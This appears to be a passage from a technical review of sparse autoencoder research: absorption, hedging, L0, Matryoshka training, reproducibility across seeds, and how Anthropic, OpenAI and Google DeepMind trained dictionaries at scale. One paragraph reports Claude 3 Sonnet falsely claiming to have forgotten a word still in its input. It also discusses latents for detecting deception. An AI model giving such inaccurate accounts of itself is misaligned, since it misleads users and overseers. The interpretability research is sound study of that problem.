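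Absorption matters most to people who want to use a latent as a detector. People usually interpret a latent by reading the examples on which it fires most strongly, and these do not show where it fails to fire. A latent that seemed to track deception could likewise miss some instances of it.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A smaller dictionary reduces absorption but causes a different fault. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied autoencoders with too few latents to give each feature its own. Ideally, such an autoencoder would represent some features properly and ignore the rest, but if the features are correlated, it can lower its reconstruction error by mixing them.

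One example from Chanin and colleagues has two perpendicular features, f₁ and f₂, and a single latent that uses the same direction for encoding and decoding. The activation is f₁ on 30% of inputs, f₁ + f₂ on 10%, and zero otherwise. A latent that points along f₁ misses f₂ whenever it occurs, which gives an average squared error of 0.1. The best direction is tilted about 17 degrees towards f₂, with about 0.3 of f₂ for every 1 of f₁, and reduces the error to 0.07. They found that adding an L1 penalty did not move the optimum, because the tilted latent fires on exactly the same inputs as the one along f₁.

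If f₂ tends to occur without f₁, the latent mixes in a negative amount of f₂, and the penalty doesn't prevent that either. The penalty helps only when f₁ and f₂ are positively correlated but each can occur alone, because the blended latent then fires more often than it should. An autoencoder with two latents learned the correct features in both cases.

Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in real models by adding 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continuing to train it. For comparison, they trained an unmodified copy on the same data. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should lose that part. They measured how far the old directions moved within the space spanned by the new latents, and subtracted the same measurement for 64 random directions.

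On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, hedging fell as dictionary width grew from 128 to 65,536 latents, but it never reached zero. It was far greater in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer. A single latent added to one dictionary of 8,192 came to respond to links to CSS files, which control the appearance of web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", the HTML attribute that such links use.

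Chanin and colleagues expect hedging to be the norm, because language models probably have many more features than any of these dictionaries have latents, and most features correlate with other features. Their largest test used 65,536 latents on a model with 2 billion parameters, so their work doesn't show how much hedging remains at the widths that the big laboratories use.

### Choosing the wrong L0

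Hedging also occurs when the dictionary is wide enough but too few latents are allowed to fire at once. *Sparse but Wrong*, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, examines this with 50 synthetic features whose firing is correlated. On average 11 are active, so the true L0 is 11. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 11 recovered all the features. With an L0 of 18 it still learned many correct latents, but with an L0 of 5 every latent was a mixture of features.

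The mixed dictionary also had a lower squared error, the usual measure. At an L0 of 5, its error was 2.73, against 4.88 for a dictionary that contained exactly the right features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that whenever L0 is below the true value, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error. Gradient descent therefore moves away from it, as it did in a smaller experiment where training started from the correct dictionary.

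This result undermines the evidence for the 2024 designs, which their inventors compared by fidelity at equal L0. If L0 is too low, a more accurate reconstruction may come from more mixing of features. Comparisons at low L0 therefore can't establish that one design finds better features than another, though the result doesn't show that the 2024 rankings were wrong.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, or whether it has a single one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it indirectly from the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. When latents mix features, pieces of the same features end up in many latents, which makes their directions more alike. In the toy model, this average was lowest at the true L0 of 11. In autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and a probe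 restricted to a few latents worked best at around the same L0. Many open autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so *Sparse but Wrong* concludes that most are too sparse.

The evidence for 200 is not very strong. One of the Gemma curves is nearly flat over a wide range, and the authors recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. *A is for Absorption* found the cleanest first-letter latents at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half, though it warns against treating these values as optimal. The two results come from different autoencoders and tasks, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they don't give users a single recommended value.

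The direction in which L0 changes during training also matters. In the toy model, an autoencoder whose L0 was gradually lowered from 20 to 11 found the correct features, while one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 kept many incorrect ones. If L0 is going to change during training, it should therefore start high.

### Matryoshka training

Wide dictionaries have more splitting and absorption, while narrow ones hedge and miss features. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) tried to get several widths from one dictionary in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. The name refers to Russian nesting dolls, and the idea came from earlier work on embeddings that remain useful when cut short.

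They put the latents in a fixed order and choose a list of sizes M, for example 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first m latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, for every m in the list:

x̂_m = b_dec + (contributions of latents 1 to m)

loss = Σ_(m in M) ‖x − x̂_m‖² + (a small term against dead latents)

The encoder runs once, and BatchTopK picks the active latents from the whole dictionary. The decoder then adds up their contributions in order and records the error at each of the five sizes. If the design uses a sparsity penalty instead of BatchTopK, each size gets its own penalty. After training, the model runs like any other autoencoder.

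The "short" example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the sizes are 1 and 2, with the S latent first and the "short" latent second, and λ is 0.4. Ignoring shrinkage, the losses on the word "short" are as follows.

| Dictionary | Ordinary loss | Matryoshka loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both latents fire | 0 + 2λ = 0.80 | (1 + λ) + (0 + 2λ) = 2.20 |
| "Short" latent absorbs S | 0 + 1.41λ = 0.57 | (2 + 0) + (0 + 1.41λ) = 2.57 |

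Absorption lowers the ordinary training loss. The Matryoshka loss also includes a first reconstruction that uses the S latent but not the "short" latent. If the S latent doesn't fire, this reconstruction misses both s and w and has an error of 2. If it fires, the reconstruction misses only w. The extra error from not firing outweighs the gain in sparsity, so the dictionary without absorption has the lower Matryoshka loss.

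Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with the five sizes above and compared them with six other designs. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05, against 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder. It used one latent on average to represent a first letter, while BatchTopK used three. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 1,000 latents had one for female words that did not activate on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents had both a latent for "Lily" and a general latent for female words that also activated on it.

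Matryoshka training made reconstruction slightly worse. At the same L0, the Matryoshka autoencoder explained 70% of the variance (FVU 0.30) and BatchTopK 72% (FVU 0.28). When Bussmann and colleagues put the reconstructions back into the language model, its loss was about the same for both designs at the larger values of L0. Training with five nested dictionary sizes took about 50% longer. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which introduced its own Matryoshka version of TopK, reports only about 25% more time per step. Matryoshka autoencoders also did well on several tests in SAEBench, and Google later used the method in Gemma Scope 2.

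Matryoshka dictionaries handle absorption better than hedging. Their first 2,048 latents are in effect a narrow autoencoder, and narrow autoencoders hedge. In the example above, the S latent could lower the first error further by tilting slightly towards w. *Feature Hedging* makes this criticism and suggests multiplying the error at each size by its own weight. Absorption subtracts the specific feature from the general latent's encoder and hedging adds it, so a suitable weight can make the two effects cancel. In a toy model with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level gave an almost perfect dictionary.

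On Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues weighted the loss for each nested dictionary at 0.75 times that of the next larger one. This improved scores for feature splitting and two other measures over both ordinary and standard Matryoshka training, and absorption stayed low. One measure of concept removal was better with higher weights on the inner dictionaries, which they could not explain. They also showed that one weight per level cannot always balance every latent.

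Later papers treat the problem as reduced but not solved. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls the Matryoshka design a strong candidate for large dictionaries but says it does not fully remove the known faults. *Tree SAE* (2026) proposes another design for features that form a hierarchy, and measures absorption and splitting with the first-letter tests from *A is for Absorption*. These tests have become a shared standard even as the designs keep changing. Because they are based on spelling, they may favour designs that are good at it.

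### Two training runs, two dictionaries

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare a dictionary against, but researchers can train the same autoencoder twice and see whether the results agree. If the features are there to find, the two runs should find mostly the same ones.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which determines the initial weights. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same MLP in Pythia-160M, a small open model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose matched them across the two autoencoders with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions,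 and called a latent shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Only 42% of the latents were shared between runs. With 131,000 latents on an MLP in the much larger Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Training more copies reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents had good automatic explanations, so any single run misses some interpretable latents that another run would find.

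The 0.7 cut-off affects these shares but isn't the main thing determining them. The similarities fell into a high cluster and a low cluster, and matching each latent to its nearest neighbour instead of pairing latents one-to-one hardly changed the result.

Agreement between training runs fell with wider dictionaries and larger k, and rose with longer training. It was also higher for ReLU and gated autoencoders with an L1 penalty than for TopK. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had earlier reported that its training runs were robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose note that previous work on GPT-2, which used ReLU and smaller dictionaries, found more than 90% of latents shared. The field's move to TopK and wider dictionaries improved fidelity but probably made the dictionaries less reproducible.

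### Canonical units

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its members can't be broken down further). Some researchers had hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find such a set.

Their test of completeness, called stitching, moves latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If adding a latent lowers the smaller one's reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, which is now counted twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they used similarity as a guide. In GPT-2 small, latents whose closest match in the smaller dictionary had a cosine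 similarity below 0.7 tended to lower the error, and the others tended to raise it.

Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 (43%) had no close match in the smaller one, which had 768. One of the unmatched latents fires on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of about 0.3. The other 57% mostly represented information that the smaller dictionary already captured, but with fewer active latents. These shares depend on the similarity cut-off for a close match, which Leask and colleagues set by inspection and lowered to 0.4 for Gemma Scope.

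To test whether latents are atomic, they trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each of 49,152 decoder directions from a GPT-2 small autoencoder. It described the Albert Einstein latent with meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A language model given explanations of a latent's meta-latents picked the original latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary autoencoder of similar size.

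Latents combine in this way because training favours sparsity. A dictionary with one latent for each of three colours and three shapes has six latents and uses two of them for a blue square, while a dictionary with one latent for each of the nine combinations uses only one. Larger dictionaries have room for the combinations, so they learn them even if the model treats colour and shape separately.

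But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The other 45% could include something specific to Einstein that no combination of general pieces captures. The experiment shows that many latents share parts with others, but not whether the parts are more fundamental than the whole. The result on completeness is firmer, though Leask and colleagues tested only two language models and not the largest dictionaries.

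### Useful without being unique

One reply is that a dictionary can be useful without being canonical. Leask and colleagues suggest trying several widths and keeping the one that works best for the task. Paulo and Belrose similarly describe an autoencoder's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition".

Someone who wants to find a direction that influences sentiment can use any dictionary that contains one. But some researchers hoped to list all of a model's features and then verify claims such as that the model will never lie. That requires a complete list, and if a third of the latents in one run appear in none of eight other runs, no single run provides one.

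The other reply is that consistency can be improved. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a latent with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though most reappeared either almost every time or almost never. The 75% average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the two studies differ in model, location in the model, width and matching rule, so the comparison doesn't show that training has become more consistent since 2025.

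The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones, and their automatic explanations more often mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues then removed latents from the reconstruction, taking out four unstable ones for every stable one to compensate for the difference in frequency. Removing the unstable latents affected the reconstruction and the language model's loss much less than removing the stable ones.

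The unstable latents also pointed into much the same region of activation space in every run, though their individual directions differed. If the model uses a region with no preferred axes, each run will end up with different ones, and more training won't make them agree. On this account, some of the disagreement between seeds is harmless, and the region is the unit to look for rather than the single latent. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in a synthetic model with known features, where the autoencoders found the right region but not the individual features.

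Their summary of earlier work lists several ways to make runs agree more, including training on text that the model itself generated and anchoring the dictionary to the data. Another is to order the latents and require progressively larger groups of them to each reconstruct the activation, as Matryoshka training does. Matryoshka training, which is aimed at reducing absorption, may therefore also make dictionaries more consistent.

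However, different runs can learn the same wrong features, because the training objective itself can favour mixed latents, as the L0 experiments show. The clearest example is ReLU with L1, which learns more consistent features across seeds than TopK but still suffers from absorption.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more consistent dictionary by pooling the latents of several runs, removing near-duplicates, and initializing a new autoencoder of the original size with those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary autoencoder and remained competitive on SAEBench. But the further training made some of its latents less reproducible, which suggests that some unstable directions help with reconstruction.

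## How did Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each train autoencoders at scale?

Most of the experiments on absorption, hedging and reproducibility used language models that a small research group can run. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wanted dictionaries for much larger models, where they faced a more basic problem. As a dictionary gets wider, a growing share of its latents stop firing during training and never start again. These dead latents use compute but contribute nothing to the reconstruction.

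### Anthropic: resampling, ghost grads and a new penalty

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues did most of their detailed analysis on a dictionary of only 4,096 latents, trained on a one-layer model. They periodically resampled dead latents, those that had not fired for many steps, by resetting their encoder weights to match activations that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. This helped, but in very wide dictionaries most latents still fired extremely rarely and had no obvious meaning.

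Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal research notes, introduced a replacement called ghost grads in January. A dead latent's encoder output is always below zero, where a ReLU has no slope, so gradient descent gets no signal about how to revive it. Ghost grads supply one in four steps:

1. Compute the reconstruction error e = x − x̂ as usual.
2. Run the autoencoder again using only the latents that have not fired for 2 million tokens, with an exponential in place of the ReLU. The exponential is always positive and always has a slope.
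3. Shrink or stretch the result to half the length of e.
4. Measure the squared distance between this result and e, rescale it to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss, and add it to the total.

The extra term pushes dead latents towards reconstructing what the live ones fail to reconstruct. The method often left no dead latents, but it roughly doubled the compute. Anthropic thought the extra compute was often justified, because more than half of the latents in a very large autoencoder could die even with resampling.

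A month later, Anthropic was less sure about ghost grads. The code had a bug that treated every latent as dead at the start of training, and fixing the bug made the loss worse. Ghost grads had also made little difference in early tests on larger models.

In the same February notes, Anthropic proposed an explanation for why latents died. Neel Nanda's replication of the 2023 work had found that the rarely firing latents all had nearly the same encoder direction, while their decoder directions looked random. Anthropic found that these latents had lost almost all their weights except those on neurons that are weakly active on every input. Because the 2023 encoder subtracted a bias from the activation before applying its weights, these neurons supplied a nearly constant input, which training used as an extra way to lower the latent's output. Anthropic concluded that the L1 penalty was killing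 latents before they learned a useful direction.

By April, Anthropic had dropped both resampling and ghost grads, because fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training under a new recipe. Its main change was to the penalty:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

Here ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of latent i's decoder column. A latent with a value of 0.5 and a column of length 2 now adds the same penalty as one with a value of 1 and a column of length 1, so Anthropic could drop its 2023 rule that every column must have length 1. The column lengths can vary freely during training, and rescaling afterwards sets them all to 1 without changing any reconstruction. Anthropic believed this was its most important change since 2023, although it had not tested every change separately.

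Anthropic now initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. It raised the penalty weight λ from zero to its final value over the first 5% of training, which probably gives latents time to learn a direction before the penalty becomes strong. It also rescaled the activations to an average length of √n, so a given λ had roughly the same effect in models of different sizes.

Anthropic judged these changes by the training loss and generally favored any that consistently lowered it by at least 1%. L0 was too unstable to judge them by. In some cases, training twice as long with half as many latents cut L0 by 30% but changed the error and the L1 term by less than 1%. Anthropic acknowledged that the loss was not what it ultimately cared about.

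### Scaling laws and Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic used the loss to work out how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between latents and training steps. Training an SAE takes compute roughly proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of steps, so for the same compute, a wider dictionary has to be trained on less data. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained many autoencoders with different splits and recorded the lowest loss for each amount of compute. That loss fell approximately as a power law of compute. The best number of latents and the best number of steps also grew as power laws, with the number of latents growing somewhat faster.

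Anthropic used these trends to choose the length of its largest run, and extrapolated the best learning rate from smaller runs. All three of its autoencoders used ReLU with the new penalty, at λ = 5, and were trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial product. The live counts in the table are calculated from the other two columns.

| Latents | Dead | Live, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
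| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

Anthropic's largest dictionary for Sonnet had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported that under 1% of latents were dead when it used its recipe on smaller models, but the recipe did not work as well on Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues expected better training procedures to reduce the number of dead latents.

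On average, each autoencoder used fewer than 300 latents per token and explained at least 65% of the variance (an FVU of at most 0.35). The April recipe, also at λ = 5, had reached an FVU of 0.16 on the residual stream of a four-layer model, using 131,072 latents with 33 active per token. This suggests that large models are much harder to reconstruct, though the comparison is not controlled.

Bricken and colleagues had studied MLP activations, but Templeton and colleagues trained the Sonnet autoencoders on the residual stream at the middle layer. The residual stream has fewer entries than the MLP, so training takes less compute. They also expected to find abstract features in the middle of the model, and hoped that using the residual stream would reduce the problem of features that several layers represent jointly.

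They found latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science and transport infrastructure. Many latents responded to the same concept in several languages, and some responded to images of their concept even though the autoencoders had been trained only on text. To test whether a latent affected behaviour, the team clamped it, fixing its value while the model ran. In one test they asked Sonnet to forget a word. Sonnet replied that it had, although a transformer cannot forget a word that is still in its input. When they clamped a latent for internal conflict to twice its highest observed value, Sonnet gave the word and said that it could not forget it.

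Anthropic was interested in such cases because it wanted to detect and reduce deception. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into them, since a model can represent lying without lying. They also had no rigorous way to check whether the latents faithfully captured the model's computations.

### OpenAI: keeping 16 million latents alive

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that up to 90% of latents died when they took no steps to prevent it. Their first remedy was tied initialisation, in which each latent's encoder direction starts parallel to its decoder direction. Anthropic's April recipe used the same initialisation, and Gao and colleagues described that as concurrent work.

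The second remedy was an auxiliary loss, AuxK, which resembles ghost grads but is simpler:

e = x − x̂

total loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α ‖e − ê‖²

Here ê is the reconstruction of the error e from dead latents alone, usually the 512 with the highest encoder outputs, and α is typically 1/32. A latent counts as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens, a definition taken from Templeton and colleagues.

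Suppose e has length 1 and only one dead latent takes part, with a direction whose cosine similarity with e is 0.3. If the latent's value is z, the auxiliary error is 1 − 0.6z + z². At z = 0.1 the slope is −0.4, so gradient descent raises the latent's value and turns its decoder direction towards e. Eventually the latent may become strong enough to compete with the live ones. Because the encoder outputs are already computed, AuxK adds only about 10% to the compute needed for training, whereas ghost grads roughly doubled it.

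In tests on GPT-2 small with 2 million latents, the two remedies together accounted for most of the reduction in dead latents. Tied initialisation also lowered the reconstruction error substantially. On GPT-4, only 7% of 16 million latents were dead at the end of training. That left about 15 million live latents, more than Anthropic's dictionary of 34 million had.

### OpenAI's scaling laws and the GPT-4 run

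Gao and colleagues took over Anthropic's method of finding the lowest error for a given amount of compute, but considered it "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders. A language model is useful for its predictions, so its loss is what matters. With an autoencoder, researchers want the latents, and a wider dictionary can have a lower error simply because it has more latents to choose from. They therefore also trained autoencoders until the error stopped improving, and fitted a formula for the final error on GPT-4 with n latents, k of them active:

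L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 log k − 0.017 log n − 0.042 log k · log n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary width n grows, and it shrinks faster when k is larger. Doubling n reduces it by about 11% at k = 32 and about 14% at k = 128. The second term does not depend on n.

| | 1 million latents | 16 million latents | No limit on width |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 32 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
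| k = 128 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

These values come from the formula. Training the 16-million-latent autoencoder until the error stopped improving would have taken more compute than OpenAI could spare, so the middle column is an extrapolation, and the last column extrapolates much further. Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor on the error. They suggested that activations may contain some structure, or noise, that sparse latents cannot capture.

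Wider dictionaries also need more data. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to reach the final error grew roughly as n to the power 0.65, where n is the dictionary width, so doubling the width required about 57% more tokens. Doubling the width also doubles the compute per token, so training takes about three times as much compute in total. Larger language models required more latents to reach the same error at the same k.

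OpenAI trained its GPT-4 autoencoder on 40 billion tokens, in passages of 64 tokens, and read the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model. Gao and colleagues wanted a layer late enough to have many features but not so late that it specialised in predicting the next token. They split the autoencoder into 512 parts because it was too large for one processor. They also wrote routines that skip the zeros in the latent vector, which in theory reduces the compute by up to a factor of six.

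When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the share of loss recovered was 98.2%. OpenAI preferred to measure how much compute it would take to train a language model from scratch to the same loss. By that measure, GPT-4 with the reconstructions was equivalent to a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Gao and colleagues also reported that many activations of their latents, especially on GPT-4, did not yet have a single clear meaning, and that a context of 64 tokens might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. Both limitations matter for judging whether the 15 million live latents are useful, because their low error alone does not show that they are.

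### Google DeepMind: scaling and basic science together

In *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, published on 19 April, Nanda (2024) said his team's two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. Google DeepMind wanted the basic science because experiments on language models are slow and nobody knows the true features, which makes it hard to tell whether a change to the training method has helped.

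Simple models with known answers seemed like a way around this problem, but the team struggled to find suitable ones. It tried compressed versions of models built with Tracr, a tool that turns a program into a transformer, and concluded that compressing them without changing the underlying algorithm might be very difficult. A toy model from Elhage and colleagues was too simple to stand in for a language model.

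Another experiment replaced the trained encoders with a search algorithm, as in the gated SAE tests. Dictionaries trained at a high L0 were better than those trained at a low L0, even when the search could use only a few latents. This agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who later found that too low an L0 produces mixed features. It also suggests that a dictionary need not be trained at the L0 a user wants afterwards.

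The team also tested Anthropic's remedies for dead latents on its own models. Ghost grads did worse than resampling, and multiplying their extra loss by the fraction of dead latents made the two about equal, so the team kept resampling. It adopted one of the training tips on Anthropic's February list, setting a momentum parameter of the Adam optimiser to zero. Anthropic itself had switched to the usual value of 0.9 by April.

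Dead latents seem to have been a smaller problem at Google. Conmy, a member of the team, commented that its Gemma-7B autoencoders had few of them except at layer 27. But in the gated SAE experiments, most latents of the ReLU autoencoders at layer 6 were dead.

Google DeepMind also tested its autoencoders on steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its output. In the longer version of the update, the team reported that a single latent for anger in GPT-2 XL worked better than an existing anger vector, while the results for a wedding vector were mixed.

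### What each laboratory took from the others

The three teams cited and tested one another's work within months, sometimes within weeks.

| Origin | Idea | What the others did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2023 | Unit-length decoder columns, and a bias that starts at a central point of the data | OpenAI used both in June 2024 |
| Anthropic, January 2024 | Ghost grads | Google DeepMind tested and modified them by April; OpenAI used a similar loss in June |
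| Anthropic, April 2024 | Scaling laws for dictionaries; column length in the penalty | OpenAI used the method for the first, and the penalty in its ReLU baselines on GPT-4, in June |
| Google DeepMind, April 2024 | Gated SAEs | OpenAI compared them with TopK in June; Anthropic replicated the gain over ReLU |
| OpenAI, June 2024 | TopK | Anthropic replicated the gain over ReLU |
| Google DeepMind, July 2024 | JumpReLU and its gradient estimate | Anthropic adopted both, with changes, by January 2025 |

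Anthropic's replication of gated and TopK SAEs matters most for convergence because Anthropic had no stake in either design. It found that both had a clearly better trade-off between L0 and error than its own ReLU autoencoders, even though it had spent less effort tuning the new designs. The two new designs performed about equally well. In one test, its researchers scored 100 latents by hand without knowing which design each came from, and found no discernible difference in interpretability.

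The new designs produced more latents that fire often. A TopK autoencoder with k = 50 had 261 latents that fired on more than 1% of tokens, against 13 for a ReLU autoencoder with an L0 of 38. At k = 100, dozens fired on more than 10% of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable. In February, Anthropic had tried replacing the L1 penalty with a tanh function. This improved fidelity, often by a wide margin, but it also led to many frequent latents, and Anthropic gave up on it because the results were harder to interpret. After the TopK results, Anthropic suspected that it had judged the tanh penalty too harshly, at least for wide dictionaries with a low L0.

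By January 2025, tanh was back. The recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) combines JumpReLU with this penalty:

λ Σᵢ tanh(4 fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖)

The tanh function rises almost linearly near zero, then levels off at 1. A latent that contributes 0.1 adds 0.38λ to the loss, one that contributes 1 adds 0.999λ, and one that contributes 2 adds almost exactly λ. For strong latents, the penalty is therefore close to a count, as Google's is, and puts almost no pressure on their values to shrink.

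Anthropic departed from Google's method in two other ways. It used the estimated gradient to train all of the autoencoder's weights, not only the thresholds. It also added a very small penalty on latents that do not fire, which gives them a signal to recover. Anthropic found this penalty "extremely helpful" against dead latents. To the same end, it set the initial encoder biases so that about 10,000 latents fire on each activation at the start of training.

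By early 2025 the laboratories agreed that a threshold should replace the plain ReLU, that the encoder should start out aligned with the decoder, and that wide dictionaries need some way to keep latents alive. They still used different losses. Much of the agreement came from reading each other's papers, so it is weaker evidence than three independent discoveries would be. However, Anthropic's replication and Google DeepMind's failure to reproduce the benefit of ghost grads show that the teams did not simply copy each other.

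### Where they stayed apart

Anthropic trained its autoencoders on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI used a late layer of GPT-4. Google DeepMind trained on MLP and attention outputs as well as the residual stream, at several depths. A latent that is easy to find in one place may be missing in another, so the resulting dictionaries are not directly comparable.

The labs' data and aims also differed. Templeton and colleagues trained on text without the human-and-assistant format used in conversations with Sonnet, but still found latents that responded to that format. They looked especially for features related to safety. Gao and colleagues focused on training SAEs reliably and measuring their quality, including whether any latent matched one of 61 known classification tasks. Google DeepMind focused more on how SAEs work.

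How much each lab released depended largely on whether its model was public. Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, and Anthropic withheld its size and left the units off certain plots. OpenAI released its code, a full set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small, and a website for browsing the latents of its GPT-4 autoencoder. Google's Gemma models have public weights, so Google could publish autoencoders that outsiders can attach to the models and test.

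## Which choices did the open releases fix in place?

At the end of July 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a suite of autoencoders for its public Gemma 2 models. It released Gemma Scope 2, for the Gemma 3 models, in December 2025. Anyone can download both suites, and a study that uses either one takes on the activation function, widths, L0 and training data that Google chose.

### What a suite costs

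Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained autoencoders on every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and on three layers of the 27B model. They chose JumpReLU because it had slightly beaten the alternatives and, unlike TopK, lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. The main release has more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million latents in total, though many latents probably overlap. Including the versions with different L0, there are over 2,000 autoencoders.

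Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that training its suite of autoencoders took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, or about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B. Autoencoders learn from a model's activations, so the team ran the Gemma models in advance and stored these. Eight billion activations from one site in one layer of the 9B model fill about 100 tebibytes, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes in all. Even so, keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once.

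Once the activations are on disk, training each extra autoencoder takes fairly little compute. For a dictionary of 131,072 latents, a batch of 4,096 activations took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, so 8 billion activations would take about a day. Google could therefore easily retrain with different settings, but outsiders would have to generate the activations first.

### What Gemma Scope 2 kept and changed

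McDougall and colleagues largely kept the 2024 training method and discuss in detail only what differs from it.

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B; a few layers of 27B and of the instruction-tuned 9B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, base and instruction-tuned |
| Layers | Every layer of 2B and 9B | Every layer, with a wider choice at four |
| Sites | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream | The same |
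| Widths | 16k and 65k (2B) or 16k and 131k (9B) at every layer; up to 1 million at a few | 16k and 256k at every layer; 16k to 1 million at four |
| L0 | Several values, from trying different λ | Targets of 10 and 100 at every layer; 10, 50 and 150 at four |
| Activation function | JumpReLU | JumpReLU |
| Sparsity penalty | λ times the number of active latents | Quadratic around a target, plus a penalty on frequent latents |
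| Steps over which λ rises from 0 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Learning rate | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Bandwidth | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Initialisation | Thresholds at 0.001, encoder as the transpose of the decoder, biases at 0 | The same |
| Data | Text of the kind used to pretrain Gemma 1 | Text of the kind used to pretrain Gemma 3; chats for the instruction-tuned models |
| Extras | One set of transcoders, for 2B | Matryoshka training, skip transcoders, crosscoders, cross-layer transcoders |

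Transcoders predict an MLP layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the input, and skip transcoders add a direct linear path from input to output. Crosscoders are autoencoders that read or reconstruct activations from several layers at once.

Both suites rescale activations to a mean squared length of 1, which makes it easier to reuse a learning rate or bandwidth at another layer or in another model. Lieberum and colleagues found that the JumpReLU paper's bandwidth of 0.001 worked well at several layers and sites of Gemma 2, and Google then used the same value for all five sizes of Gemma 3.

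The approach to instruction-tuned models did change. In 2024 the team trained autoencoders for these models from scratch, on ordinary documents wrapped in Gemma's chat format. In 2025 it started with the base models' autoencoders and continued training them on replies that Gemma 3 had written to prompts from two public chat datasets. The newer approach assumes that instruction tuning leaves most of a model's features in place. Lieberum and colleagues had found some support for this, as autoencoders from the base model raised the loss of the instruction-tuned 9B model only slightly more than those trained on the tuned model itself.

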